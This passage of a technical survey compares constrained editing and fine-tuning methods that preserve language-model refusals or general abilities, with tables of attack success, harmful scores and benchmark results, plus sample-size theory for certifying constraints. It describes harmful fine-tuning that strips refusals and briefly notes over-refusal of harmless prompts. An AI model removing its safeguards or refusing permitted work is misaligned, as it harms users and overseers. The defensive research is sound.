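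Ikram and colleagues prove that the exact null space of a layer's inputs lies inside the null space of G for that layer. If a weight change leaves the layer's output the same on every reference example, the final outputs cannot change, so JΔθ = 0 on each example and ΔθᵀGΔθ = 0. The converse fails when a change in the layer's output doesn't affect the final outputs. AlphaEdit's exact constraint is therefore a more restrictive special case of CrispEdit's. Its guarantee is stronger because it holds for edits of any size, while the extra directions CrispEdit allows are safe only to second order.

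The clearest evidence for using curvature comes from a small image classifier that Ikram and colleagues trained on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing. At the same accuracy on clothing, projection with G or its K-FAC approximation preserved more accuracy on digits than projection with the covariance of layer inputs, which Adam-NSCL uses.

The experiments on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct used 3,000 edits from each of three datasets. The edited models generated their own answers, which another language model graded. All figures in the table are percentages.

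| Dataset | Method | Edits correct, question in a Q&A template | Edits correct, question alone | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unedited model | – | – | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
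| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 69.3 | 74.0 |

CrispEdit preserved general abilities much better than AlphaEdit. However, when the question appeared alone, AlphaEdit's edits worked more often on two of the three datasets, by a wide margin on WikiBigEdit. The ability tests used 200 questions each, so differences of two or three points from the unedited model could be due to chance.

AlphaEdit's losses here also conflict with the stability that Suresh and Hariharan found up to 3,000 edits. The two groups used different software and scoring, and neither paper resolves the disagreement.

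The comparison doesn't isolate the projector's effect, because CrispEdit also edits by gradient descent and changes later layers. Ikram and colleagues tested that effect separately by removing the projection from CrispEdit, and the same fine-tuning then badly damaged general abilities. But removing the projector from AlphaEdit had made little difference.

### Too small or too large

Ikram and colleagues find AlphaEdit's constraint too restrictive, while Yang and colleagues find that its projector restricts almost nothing. These findings are compatible because they concern different subspaces. When the covariance of the preserved keys has full rank, their exact null space contains no edits, whereas the truncated null space contains nearly every edit and so protects little. Cut-offs between these extremes give up some edit success for specificity.

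A projector either allows or completely blocks changes along each direction. With a cut-off of 0.01, it allows changes along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.0099 and blocks them along one with an eigenvalue of 0.0101, though moving along either does almost the same damage. MEMIT instead penalizes movement along each direction in proportion to its eigenvalue. This helps explain why restoring the penalty inside the truncated subspace made BetaEdit more durable.

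The number of edits also matters. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in batches of 100, and at that scale limiting the size of each edit was enough. Liu and colleagues made 5,000 to 10,000 single edits. Small amounts of leakage added up over that many edits, and LLaMA3-8B collapsed without a penalty on K₀.

CrispEdit's projection is approximate too. It blocks the directions that account for 70% or 90% of the total curvature, depending on the dataset, and allows edits along the rest. The original optimization problem sets a limit ε on the change, but the algorithm never checks the actual change against it.

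For a single layer, such a check would take little computation. The squared leakage ‖ΔK₀‖² equals the trace of ΔK₀K₀ᵀΔᵀ, which a developer can compute from the stored covariance after every edit, without running the model. A rising value would show that the projector was failing. The check would still miss some damage, because edits to earlier layers change the keys that reach later ones, and the stored covariance describes only the original keys.

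## Preserving safety and abilities during fine-tuning

Someone who edits a model chooses which facts to change, but fine-tuning changes whatever lowers the loss on the training examples, which can include the model's refusals. Most methods for this problem preserve safety while the model learns a customer's task. Others preserve general abilities during safety training, which can damage them.

### How much safety fine-tuning removes

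Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction ΔW = BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, but training corrections this small can still remove a model's refusals.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to sort news articles by topic, and *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same model on GSM8K arithmetic. Both mixed varying shares of unsafe examples into the training data and measured the harmful score, which is the share of replies to new malicious prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. The score was 2.4% before fine-tuning.

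| Unsafe share of the training data | Harmful score, news topics | Harmful score, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 56.0% |
| 15% | 24.4% | 34.0% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 60.0% |

Fine-tuning on harmless news articles did no measurable damage, but fine-tuning on harmless arithmetic more than tripled the score. In the arithmetic column, the score is lower with 15% unsafe data than with 10%, so individual runs evidently vary by many points. A small difference between two defences is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

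Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, also found that harmless data had inconsistent effects across datasets and training settings. They therefore made 5% of their training data unsafe, which raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not refuse from 2.7% to 60.6%. Most tests of defences include unsafe examples in this way, so they provide good evidence about resistance to an attacker but less about protection from an ordinary customer's data.

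### Weight differences

The least demanding way to define a constraint requires no safety data. Developers of open models often publish both a base model and an aligned version with instruction and safety training. For each layer, the difference V = W_aligned − W_base is the change that training made to the weights. Safe LoRA treats the subspace spanned by V as the safe one. After fine-tuning, it projects a layer's correction onto this subspace only if the similarity between the original and projected corrections is below a chosen threshold, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains.

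Suppose the safe subspace is the first coordinate axis and the correction is (3, 4). Its projection is (3, 0), and the cosine of the angle between the two is 0.6. Safe LoRA leaves the correction unchanged if the threshold is 0.5, but replaces it with (3, 0) if the threshold is 0.7, which discards most of what the layer learned.

The threshold may explain why Safe LoRA is unreliable. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested it at the default threshold of 0.5. On Gemma-3-4B, it cut attack success from 48.9% to 4.0% with no loss on the new task. On Llama-3.2-3B, attack success was 62.1% with Safe LoRA and 60.6% without it. When they lowered the threshold to 0.35, Safe LoRA projected very few of the corrections and made almost no difference.

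Their own method, CSULoRA, shrinks the questionable part of a correction instead of deleting it. It splits each correction into four blocks, according to whether its input and output sides lie in the subspaces that V spans. It keeps the fully aligned block, where both sides do, and divides every other block b by 1 + E_b/E_ref, where E_b is the block's squared size and E_ref is the squared size of the fully aligned block plus 5% of the total squared size. For example, if the fully aligned block holds 10% of the total and one other block holds the remaining 90%, E_ref is 15% of the total, and CSULoRA divides the other block by 7. Attack success fell to 1.7% on Llama and 1.4% on Gemma. However, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues counted refusals by matching typical phrases, so these results do not show whether the remaining replies were harmful.

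AsFT applies the same idea during training. It adds the penalty λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖² to the task loss, where C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects onto the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues moved Llama-2-7B-Chat's parameters along the alignment direction and along the direction in which harmful fine-tuning had moved them. They found that the model stayed safe over much greater distances along the alignment direction, and that the two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0006.

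The second finding is weak evidence that the perpendicular directions are especially harmful, because in a space with so many dimensions nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one. Random directions had a cosine of 0.0085, which corresponds to an angle of 89.5° instead of 89.96°. At that angle, more than 99.99% of a random update's squared length is perpendicular to the alignment direction. If C keeps only that one direction, AsFT's penalty is almost the same as an ordinary penalty on the size of the update. If V is a square matrix of full rank, C is the identity and the penalty disappears.

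The subspace also contains an obviously unsafe update, ΔW = −V, which turns the aligned model back into the base model. Safe LoRA's projector and AsFT's penalty both allow this update in full. Harmful fine-tuning apparently does not move the weights in that direction in practice, but the constraint does not prevent it. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call the weight-difference subspace only a proxy for safety, since it may also include other things the model learned during alignment.

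### Activations on harmful prompts

GuardSpace, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses null-space projection, which is also used in continual learning and model editing. It runs 520 harmful prompts through the model, collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X, and builds a projector P such that PX = 0. During fine-tuning, the layer computes (W′ + BAP)x, with W′ frozen. Because PX = 0, the layer's outputs on the harmful prompts stay the same however much B and A change.

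A second part of the method initializes B and A. It factors WXXᵀ by singular value decomposition and builds the adapters from the 128 components with the smallest singular values, which contribute least to the model's behaviour on harmful prompts. The rest stays in the frozen part W′.

The projector accounts for most of the method's safety benefit. In the arithmetic test with 10% unsafe data, the harmful score was 3.6% for the full method, 5.2% without the special starting point and 52.0% without the projector. The projector's effect here is much clearer than that of AlphaEdit's projector on factual edits.

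| Method | Harmful score, harmless data only | 10% unsafe data | 20% unsafe data | Arithmetic accuracy, 10% unsafe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8.8% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 23.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 36.0% | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 14.4% | 20.8% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 28.0% |

On harmless data, AsFT and GuardSpace both kept the harmful score near the original 2.4%. GuardSpace did better only with unsafe data. On one of the three models tested, Gemma-2-9B, arithmetic accuracy fell from 77.2% before fine-tuning to 70.2% with GuardSpace. Mixing safe examples into the training data gave the same harmful score as GuardSpace, 2.8%, and an accuracy of 76.2%.

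The exact guarantee applies only to the tokens of the listed prompts. If the projector is exact in every layer, the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply stay the same, but the later words of the reply are new inputs that X does not contain. It is also doubtful that the projector would be exact. Most layers of Llama-2-7B take inputs with 4,096 entries, and 520 prompts with 20 tokens each would supply 10,400 input vectors, enough to span every direction. The projector would then need a cut-off for small eigenvalues, which would allow some leakage.

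The evidence that GuardSpace protects against prompts outside its list is experimental. The harmful score was 24.8% with 120 prompts in the list and fell to between 4% and 6% with more than about 220, after which adding prompts made little difference. Projectors built from three different collections of harmful prompts all did better than AsFT. A few hundred prompts evidently covered much of what these tests contained, but the attacks consisted of examples from public datasets and were not designed to get around GuardSpace.

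### Safety gradients

Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) uses gradients of the safety loss to find a low-dimensional subspace, then removes the components of each task gradient that conflict with it. A-GEM does something similar with the gradient on old examples, and both methods have first-order guarantees.

SPF and Safe LoRA both use a safety subspace, but in opposite ways. SPF removes harmful movement inside its subspace because the safety loss is sensitive there, whereas Safe LoRA removes movement outside its subspace because V points along changes that safety training has already made. Applying SPF's rule to Safe LoRA's subspace would block the updates that Safe LoRA keeps.

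SafeGrad also detects conflicts between task and safety gradients and projects out the conflicting components. When Chen and colleagues tested it while developing SPARD, the average attack success rate was 30% on Qwen-2.5-7B but 72% on LLaMA-3.2-3B, and training took 54% longer. The LLaMA result shows that removing conflicting components at each step does not guarantee a safe model at the end of training.

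### Loss on safe examples

The remaining methods keep examples of harmful requests paired with safe replies and use them throughout training. Lisa alternates between two stages, one training on the customer's data and the other on the safe examples. Each stage includes a proximal term, (ρ/2) times the squared distance from the point where the other stage stopped.

In the earlier two-parameter problem, the old loss 2x² had a limit of 0.02, and the new task pulled the model towards (1, 1). If Lisa is applied to this problem with ρ = 1 and each stage runs to completion, y approaches 1 while x alternates between 0.56 after the task stage and 0.11 after the safety stage. The old loss alternates between 0.62 and 0.025, so the result depends on which stage comes last. A larger ρ brings the two points closer together, and they merge at x = 0.2. A fixed penalty with coefficient 1 gave the same point,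 where the old loss is four times the limit. Lisa re-measures the safety loss but never compares it with a limit.

SPARD does make this comparison. It minimizes the task loss subject to a limit τ on the safety loss, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a gradient step on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Draw a batch of safe examples and measure the loss ℓ on it.
3. If ℓ is at most τ, keep the parameters as they are.
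4. Otherwise compute the safety gradient g and subtract αg, where α is the smaller of (ℓ − τ)/‖g‖² and a cap.

The first value of α gives the linearized projection described earlier. Chen and colleagues used a limit of 0.2 and a single safe example per batch. Using a single example also prevents a very low loss on one example from offsetting a high loss on another, as could happen under a limit on the average.

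In the experiments, the cap equalled the learning rate, 0.00005. If the loss exceeds the limit by 0.1, the cap takes effect unless the gradient's norm is above about 45. When the cap takes effect, step 4 is an ordinary gradient step on the safe example, and SPARD amounts to replaying safe examples only when the safety loss is above the limit. Removing the cap reduced average attack success from 9.5% to 5.0%, but it also reduced arithmetic accuracy from 85.8% to 81.9%.

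Chen and colleagues added unsafe examples equal to 10% of the task data and repeated the test with four sources of unsafe examples. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 1 (safest) to 5, and the attack success rate is the share of replies rated above 2. The SafeInstr method in the table mixes randomly chosen safe examples into the training data.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen-2.5-7B: arithmetic accuracy | LLaMA-3.2-3B: attack success | LLaMA-3.2-3B: arithmetic accuracy |
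|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.0% | 77.7% | 30.6% | 62.3% |
| No defence | 87.9% | 86.8% | 91.4% | 72.3% |
| SafeInstr | 73.6% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| SafeGrad | 30.2% | 85.7% | 71.8% | 64.3% |
| Lisa | 19.1% | 78.5% | 24.2% | 65.0% |
| SPARD | 9.5% | 85.8% | 12.1% | 71.2% |

Lisa kept Qwen about as safe as before, but the model learned almost nothing from the arithmetic data. With SPARD, accuracy was only about one point lower than with undefended training, and training took 8% longer. When Chen and colleagues replaced arithmetic with science questions, undefended training raised Qwen's attack success to 40.3%, and SPARD brought it down to 14.5%. SPARD also works without LoRA: when all the parameters of a 1.7-billion-parameter model were trained, it cut attack success from 74.0% to 17.4%.

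SPARD's models were safer than the originals, so the method evidently taught them new refusals as well as preserving old ones. The source of the safe examples therefore matters. Chen and colleagues took the safe examples, the unsafe examples and the test prompts from separate portions of the same four collections. The results show strong protection against familiar kinds of request, as scored by one judge model, but provide less evidence about kinds that the safe examples do not cover.

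### Which safe examples to keep

Chen and colleagues tested how the choice of safe examples affects attack success. They scored each candidate by its highest cosine similarity to any fine-tuning example, then trained with sets of increasing average similarity. Attack success fell from 68.8% with the least similar examples to 11.4% with moderately to highly similar ones, but rose to 16.6% when the average similarity reached about 0.94. They attribute the rise to redundancy, since examples that are all alike cover few kinds of harm.

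The fine-tuning data in this test included the unsafe examples, so "similar to the fine-tuning data" could mean similar to the attack. In a plot of the selected examples, the highest-scoring ones cluster around the attack data, which supports this reading. A company that fine-tunes models for customers has their data, so it can select examples this way. The selection may work less well when the fine-tuning data contain nothing that resembles the requests the model should refuse.

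SPARD balances relevance against variety with a determinantal point process, which gives each possible set of examples a probability proportional to the determinant of their similarity matrix, multiplied by q^(2β) for each example. The relevance score of an example is q, and β = 4. For two examples with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is small if they are near duplicates.

Suppose one pair has relevance 0.95 each and similarity 0.95, while another has relevance 0.85 each and similarity 0.5. The first pair scores 0.44 × 0.0975 ≈ 0.043 and the second scores 0.074 × 0.75 ≈ 0.056, so the less relevant but more varied pair scores higher. SPARD adds examples one at a time, choosing the one that most increases the determinant of the weighted matrix. On Qwen, average attack success was 9.5% with this selection, 15.9% with random examples and 16.5% with the most relevant ones. Even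 random examples gave a lower rate than Lisa, so the alternating updates also help reduce attack success.

### Protecting abilities while training safety

Safety training can reduce a model's general abilities, an effect known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* introduces NSPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains for safety under the constraint of preserving those abilities. For each prompt, the model writes several replies, a safety classifier scores them, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. Before each update, NSPO projects every layer's gradient into the null space of that layer's inputs on 1,000 general examples, drawn from common-sense questions, mathematics and code. In practice, it counts a direction as part of the null space if its eigenvalue is at most 0.0005.

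The table shows results for three tests of harmful requests, where lower is better, and three tests of ability, where higher is better.

| Test | Llama3-8B before | Llama3-8B with NSPO | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B with NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful replies) | 7.5% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful replies) | 34.2% | 16.8% | 41.9% | 19.5% |
| ALERT (harmful replies) | 3.8% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 0.8% |
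| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 75.4% | 76.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 96.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

These are large gains in safety for small losses elsewhere. Another method, W-DOOR, reached similar safety on Qwen, but arithmetic accuracy fell to 57.9%. Comparisons that change only the constraint also show the projector's effect. Without any constraint, reinforcement learning made the models safe but badly damaged their abilities. The usual remedy, a KL penalty towards the original model, preserved the abilities but lost much of the safety gain, because it also preserves the original model's unsafe replies.

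These tests may miss the abilities most at risk from safety training. A model can become safer by refusing more questions, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. None of the seven ability tests consists of such questions, and they are rare in the domains that the 1,000 protected examples come from.

Two further experiments measured the trade-off between preserving abilities and improving safety. Raising the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000 preserved abilities better but made the models less safe, because more examples leave fewer free directions for safety training. Lowering the eigenvalue cut-off also left fewer free directions and had the same effect.

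### Two protected directions

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OGPSA, which protects far fewer directions than NSPO. It uses 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. It computes one gradient from each set, g₁ and g₂, and removes from every safety update the component that lies in the plane they span. To first order, the updates then leave the average loss on each set unchanged. In a model with seven billion parameters, OGPSA blocks only two directions in parameter space, whereas NSPO's projector can block thousands of input directions in each layer.

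The constraint is weak, so OGPSA updates it by recomputing the two gradients every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model imitates given answers, and every 5 steps in direct preference optimization (DPO), where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Like GEM, OGPSA does not measure how far the losses have already risen, so it does not correct errors from earlier steps.

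Sun and colleagues trained models on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. They compared OGPSA with replay, which added 10,000 general examples. StrongReject and WildChat measure safe behaviour on harmful requests, SimpleQA tests short factual answers, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Higher scores are better on all four benchmarks.

| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval |
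|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before safety training | 44.8% | 16.0% | 3.33% | 64.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 95.5% | 65.8% | 0.53% | 51.9% |
| The same, with replay | 73.2% | 35.2% | 3.49% | 56.9% |
| The same, with OGPSA | 97.1% | 63.6% | 3.03% | 64.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, before safety training | 56.6% | 15.8% | 1.90% | 67.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.9% | 59.4% | 0.28% | 43.3% |
| The same, with replay | 75.7% | 17.6% | 4.05% | 59.2% |
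| The same, with OGPSA | 94.5% | 45.8% | 3.28% | 57.7% |

On Qwen, OGPSA raised the SimpleQA score by only 2.5 percentage points, from 0.53% to 3.03%, though the original model scored just 3.33%. It recovered more on IFEval, where the score rose by 12 points. Replay did slightly better on SimpleQA but lost much of the gain in safety.

On Llama, protecting the model's abilities reduced the safety gains more. Compared with unconstrained training, OGPSA recovered 14 points on IFEval but scored 14 points lower on WildChat and 5 points lower on StrongReject. Safety scores on both models still ended well above their starting levels. Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, so their results, like NSPO's, don't show how often the models refused harmless requests.

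The choice of reference data determined which abilities the model kept. When trained with DPO alone, Qwen scored 1.57% on SimpleQA without projection. Protecting only the gradient for truthful answers raised the score to 3.17%, while protecting only the gradient for helpful answers raised it to 1.94%. Protecting both gradients worked about as well with 50 examples of each kind as with 200.

Updating the two gradients mattered more than the number of examples. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, the SimpleQA score ended at 1.50%, slightly worse than with no projection. Recomputing them every 5 steps gave 3.35%. Computing them once did give the highest MMLU score, 74.9%, so old gradients did not harm every ability.

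### Steering instead of training

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes temporary changes to a model's hidden states and leaves its weights unchanged. To constrain these changes, it collects the final-layer states for 20,000 neutral prompts and protects the directions in which these states vary most. A small network, trained with scores from a reward model, estimates how good the reply is likely to be. For each new word, *DNAlign* takes 100 gradient steps to find a change in the hidden state that raises this estimate, then removes the part of the change in the protected directions and applies the rest.

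Since the weights do not change, no changes accumulate from one conversation to the next, and the developer can switch the method off. However, the method slows generation every time it is used. Generating replies to 1,000 prompts one at a time took 124 minutes, compared with 51 for the unmodified Qwen-7B. In batches of ten, it took 12.4 minutes instead of 10.6.

On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the average reward rose from 0.14 to 1.23 for Vicuna-7B and from 0.55 to 0.94 for Qwen-7B. On ToxiGen, a set of toxic prompts, Qwen's score rose 229% from a low starting point to reach 0.55. Dang and colleagues measured these gains with the same reward model that supplied the training scores. That model also rewards helpfulness, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer harmful replies. Overall quality, as rated by a separate judge model, improved less, from 5.4 to 6.2 out of 10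 for Vicuna and from 7.2 to 7.4 for Qwen. These ratings fell slightly on some sets of harmless prompts.

### Which side to constrain

When a task and a safety behaviour depend on overlapping directions, protecting one slows learning of the other. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (0.8, 0.6). A developer who protects safety removes the first component of the task update and keeps (0, 0.6), which lowers the task loss at 36% of the original rate. A developer who protects the task removes the component of (1, 0) along (0.8, 0.6) and keeps (0.36, −0.48), which lowers the safety loss at 36% of its original rate. The slowdown is the same in both cases, and the choice of constraint determines whether it affects the task or safety.

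| Method | What it protects | What defines the constraint | Updated during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, AsFT | Safety | Weights of the base and aligned models | No |
| GuardSpace | Safety | 520 harmful prompts | No |
| Lisa | Safety | Safe examples | Yes, but without a limit |
| SPARD | Safety | Safe examples equal to 3% of the task data | Yes, measured against a limit |
| NSPO | Abilities | 1,000 general examples | No |
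| OGPSA | Abilities | 400 general examples | Directions only |
| DNAlign | Abilities | 20,000 neutral prompts | No |

Protecting safety is the natural choice when a customer supplies the new data, because the developer controls the constraint but not the data. The customer can also easily notice slow learning by measuring accuracy on the task, but no one may notice that the model refuses less often until someone makes a harmful request. Protecting abilities makes sense when the developer runs the safety training and can continue until the model is safe enough. However, general ability is much broader than refusal, and a few hundred or thousand examples can represent only part of it.

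Comparisons of the published numbers call for caution because the groups used different tests and judges, and the largest model in these experiments has only 9 billion parameters. Lisa, for example, was the strongest of the earlier methods in Chen and colleagues' test on Qwen, but in Zhang and colleagues' test on harmless arithmetic data, the better of its two versions had a harmful score of 14.4%, compared with 8.8% for no defence.

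NSPO and OGPSA protect a model's abilities only during safety training. If a customer later fine-tunes the model, neither method limits the damage to the refusals it learned in safety training, so the developer would also need a safety constraint during that fine-tuning.

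## Constraints estimated from samples

GuardSpace builds its projector from 520 harmful prompts, and SPARD limits the loss on stored safe examples. In both cases the developer cares mainly about requests outside the sample. How much the developer can infer about those requests from the sample depends on how it was chosen and whether the model trained on it.

### What a test can certify

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and a developer tests it on n requests drawn independently at random. The model passes every test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 4.9% for p = 1% and n = 300. If it passes all 300, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 1% of requests. This upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in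 a million takes about 3 million.

This reasoning fails if the tests influenced the model. A model that trained on the 300 tests may have memorized the right answers. Using the tests to choose among models causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions that each fail independently on 1% of requests. The chance that at least one version passes all 300 tests is 99%, so finding such a version is no evidence that its failure rate is below 1%. The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% chance of error among the 100 versions. A perfect score then shows only that the failure rate is below 2.5%.

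If a finished model fails some tests, or if the constraint concerns a loss between 0 and 1, the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) uses it to check a solution after computing it. The average over n fresh tests is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2nε²). At 95% confidence, 185 tests are enough for ε = 0.1 and about 18,400 for ε = 0.01. The number of parameters doesn't matter, because the model was fixed before the tests began.

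### Probably approximately correct constrained learning

The number of parameters does matter when the model learns from the same samples that define its constraints. Chamon and Ribeiro extend a standard theory of learning from samples, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, to this case. A method succeeds in their sense if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a model that is

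- near-optimal: its expected new loss is at most ε above the best value that any model satisfying the constraints can reach, and
- near-feasible: each average loss exceeds its limit by at most ε, and each limit on individual inputs holds except on a share ε of them.

Their sample size for each constraint is C(d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where C is an unspecified constant. The VC dimension d is the largest number of examples that the available models can label in every possible way, and for neural networks it tends to grow with the number of parameters. One of the low-rank corrections described earlier has about 65,000 trainable weights. If d is also 65,000, C is 1 and ε is 0.1, the sample size is about 6.5 million examples, compared with 185 for testing a finished model. This formula covers the worst case, so real training may need far fewer examples, but the developer cannot tell how many.

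The paper's first result is that minimizing the average new loss under the sampled constraints succeeds whenever the same models are learnable without constraints. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, a later paper by Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), gives an example where this method fails. It has two candidate models and two constraints that depend on the same random number, whose expected value is zero. The better model meets both limits exactly on the full distribution. On a sample, it breaks one limit if the number averages above zero and the other if it averages below. The better model is therefore almost surely ruled out, leaving the other model, whose new loss is twice as high. That model does satisfy both constraints, so the error reduces performance but not safety. Adding a small tolerance to the sampled limits would avoid the error, given enough data.

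The practical algorithm is dual ascent, described earlier, applied to sample averages. A limit on individual inputs needs one multiplier per sampled input. The theory makes four main assumptions:

- The losses are bounded and convex in the model's outputs, though not necessarily in its parameters.
- The network can imitate every function in some larger, convex class to within ν.
- Some parameter setting satisfies the limits with room to spare, on the full distribution and on every sample.
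- Training comes within a known distance of the lowest Lagrangian value for any multipliers.

The imperfect imitation can raise the new loss by up to (1 + the sum of the multipliers)·M·ν, where M is an upper bound on how steep the losses are. With M = 1, ν = 0.01 and a multiplier of 2.25, the increase is at most 0.0325, and more data does not reduce this bound.

Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without a constraint, about 8% of its predictions on test data changed when the person's recorded gender was reversed. With a limit on this change for every training example, less than 1% of the test predictions changed. The constraint carried over well to new people, although they came from the same dataset.

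### Finding one model that satisfies the limits

The convergence theorem for this algorithm covers only the value of the Lagrangian, but a developer needs one model that meets the constraints. As in the earlier patrol example, several models may minimize the Lagrangian at the right multipliers, and *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) notes that some of them may violate the constraints. In the earlier cosine problem, where the right multiplier is 1, one of the two minimizers, x = π/2, exceeds the limit by 0.5. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) notes that the last or best model from training often performs well in practice, so this problem may be rare, but the theorem does not rule it out.

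In August 2026, Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias extended the theory to non-convex losses, such as failure rates, in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*. They study kernel models, which predict from a new input's similarity to the training inputs, and let the model's permitted size grow slowly with the number of samples. The estimate of the best achievable loss then approaches the true value as data accumulate, with no permanent error from imperfect imitation. Under a favourable smoothness condition, the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data.

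Feasibility is harder to guarantee because the multipliers determine only an average of several models' constraint values, and a single model may be unable to match that average. Rahimi and colleagues call the largest such mismatch the closure–realization gap. Under this definition, the gap is 0.5 in the cosine problem. They also construct a learning problem where the gap is 0.25 and the returned model can exceed its limit by that amount, however much data it learns from. If the gap is zero and the models learned from samples approach the right one as the sample size grows, the returned model becomes near-optimal and near-feasible with enough data.

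The amount of data needed depends on unknown features of the distribution, such as how much slack the limits leave. Rahimi and colleagues prove that, for models this flexible, no single sample size works for every distribution. The theorem therefore cannot tell a developer when to stop collecting data, and it does not cover neural networks. *AL-CoLe* (2025) instead uses the augmented Lagrangian to reach near-feasibility, but Rahimi and colleagues point out that this requires stricter conditions on the problem and a well-chosen penalty parameter.

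### The scenario approach

The scenario approach gives more precise numbers for a narrower class of problems. Calafiore and Campi consider a problem with d parameters, a linear objective and a constraint that must hold for every possible value of some uncertain quantity. For a language model, this corresponds to a separate limit for each prompt. They draw n values at random and find the best solution that satisfies the n corresponding constraints. If every constraint is convex, the expected probability that this solution violates a new constraint is at most d/(n + 1).

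The proof relies on support constraints, those whose removal would change the solution. If we draw n + 1 constraints, set one aside at random and solve the problem with the rest, the solution can violate the omitted constraint only if it is a support constraint of the full problem. A convex problem with d parameters has at most d support constraints, so the probability of a violation is at most d/(n + 1).

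With 10 parameters and 999 samples, the bound is 1%. With 65,536 parameters and 1,000 samples, it is about 65, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. A whole language model has billions of parameters, and its constraints are not convex in them.

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replace the expected value with a confidence statement. The probability that the solution violates more than a share ε of all constraints is at most

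Σ C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For d = 1 this is (1 − ε)ⁿ, the formula for testing a finished model. The bound is exact when the problem always has d support constraints, so no general analysis of convex problems can improve on it. The table compares how many samples it takes to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. In every row, the final model satisfies all the samples.

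| How the developer uses the samples | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Tests one finished model | 299 |
| Tests 100 versions and keeps one that passes | 757 |
| Fits 10 parameters of a convex problem | about 1,570 |
| Fits 65,536 parameters of a convex problem | about 6.6 million |

More recent bounds depend on how many samples determined the solution. *Improved Compression Bounds for Scenario Decision Making* (2025) describes this "wait-and-judge" approach. After solving the problem, the developer finds a small subset of the samples that would have led to the same solution, and calculates the bound from the subset's size instead of from d. *Scen-Opt* (2026) calls this a turning point in the theory. The approach could in principle give a useful bound for a large network. However, ordinary replay changes the parameters slightly on every safe example, so the subset would contain nearly all of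 them. SPARD might do better because it makes no correction when an example's loss is within the limit.

### Subspaces estimated from samples

Null-space methods use samples to estimate a matrix Σ, the average of kkᵀ over a layer's inputs k. They then protect the eigenvectors of the estimate Σ̂ that have large eigenvalues. The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 limits how far these eigenvectors can be from the true ones. In the version given by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the angle θ between a true eigenvector and its estimate satisfies

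sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / gap.

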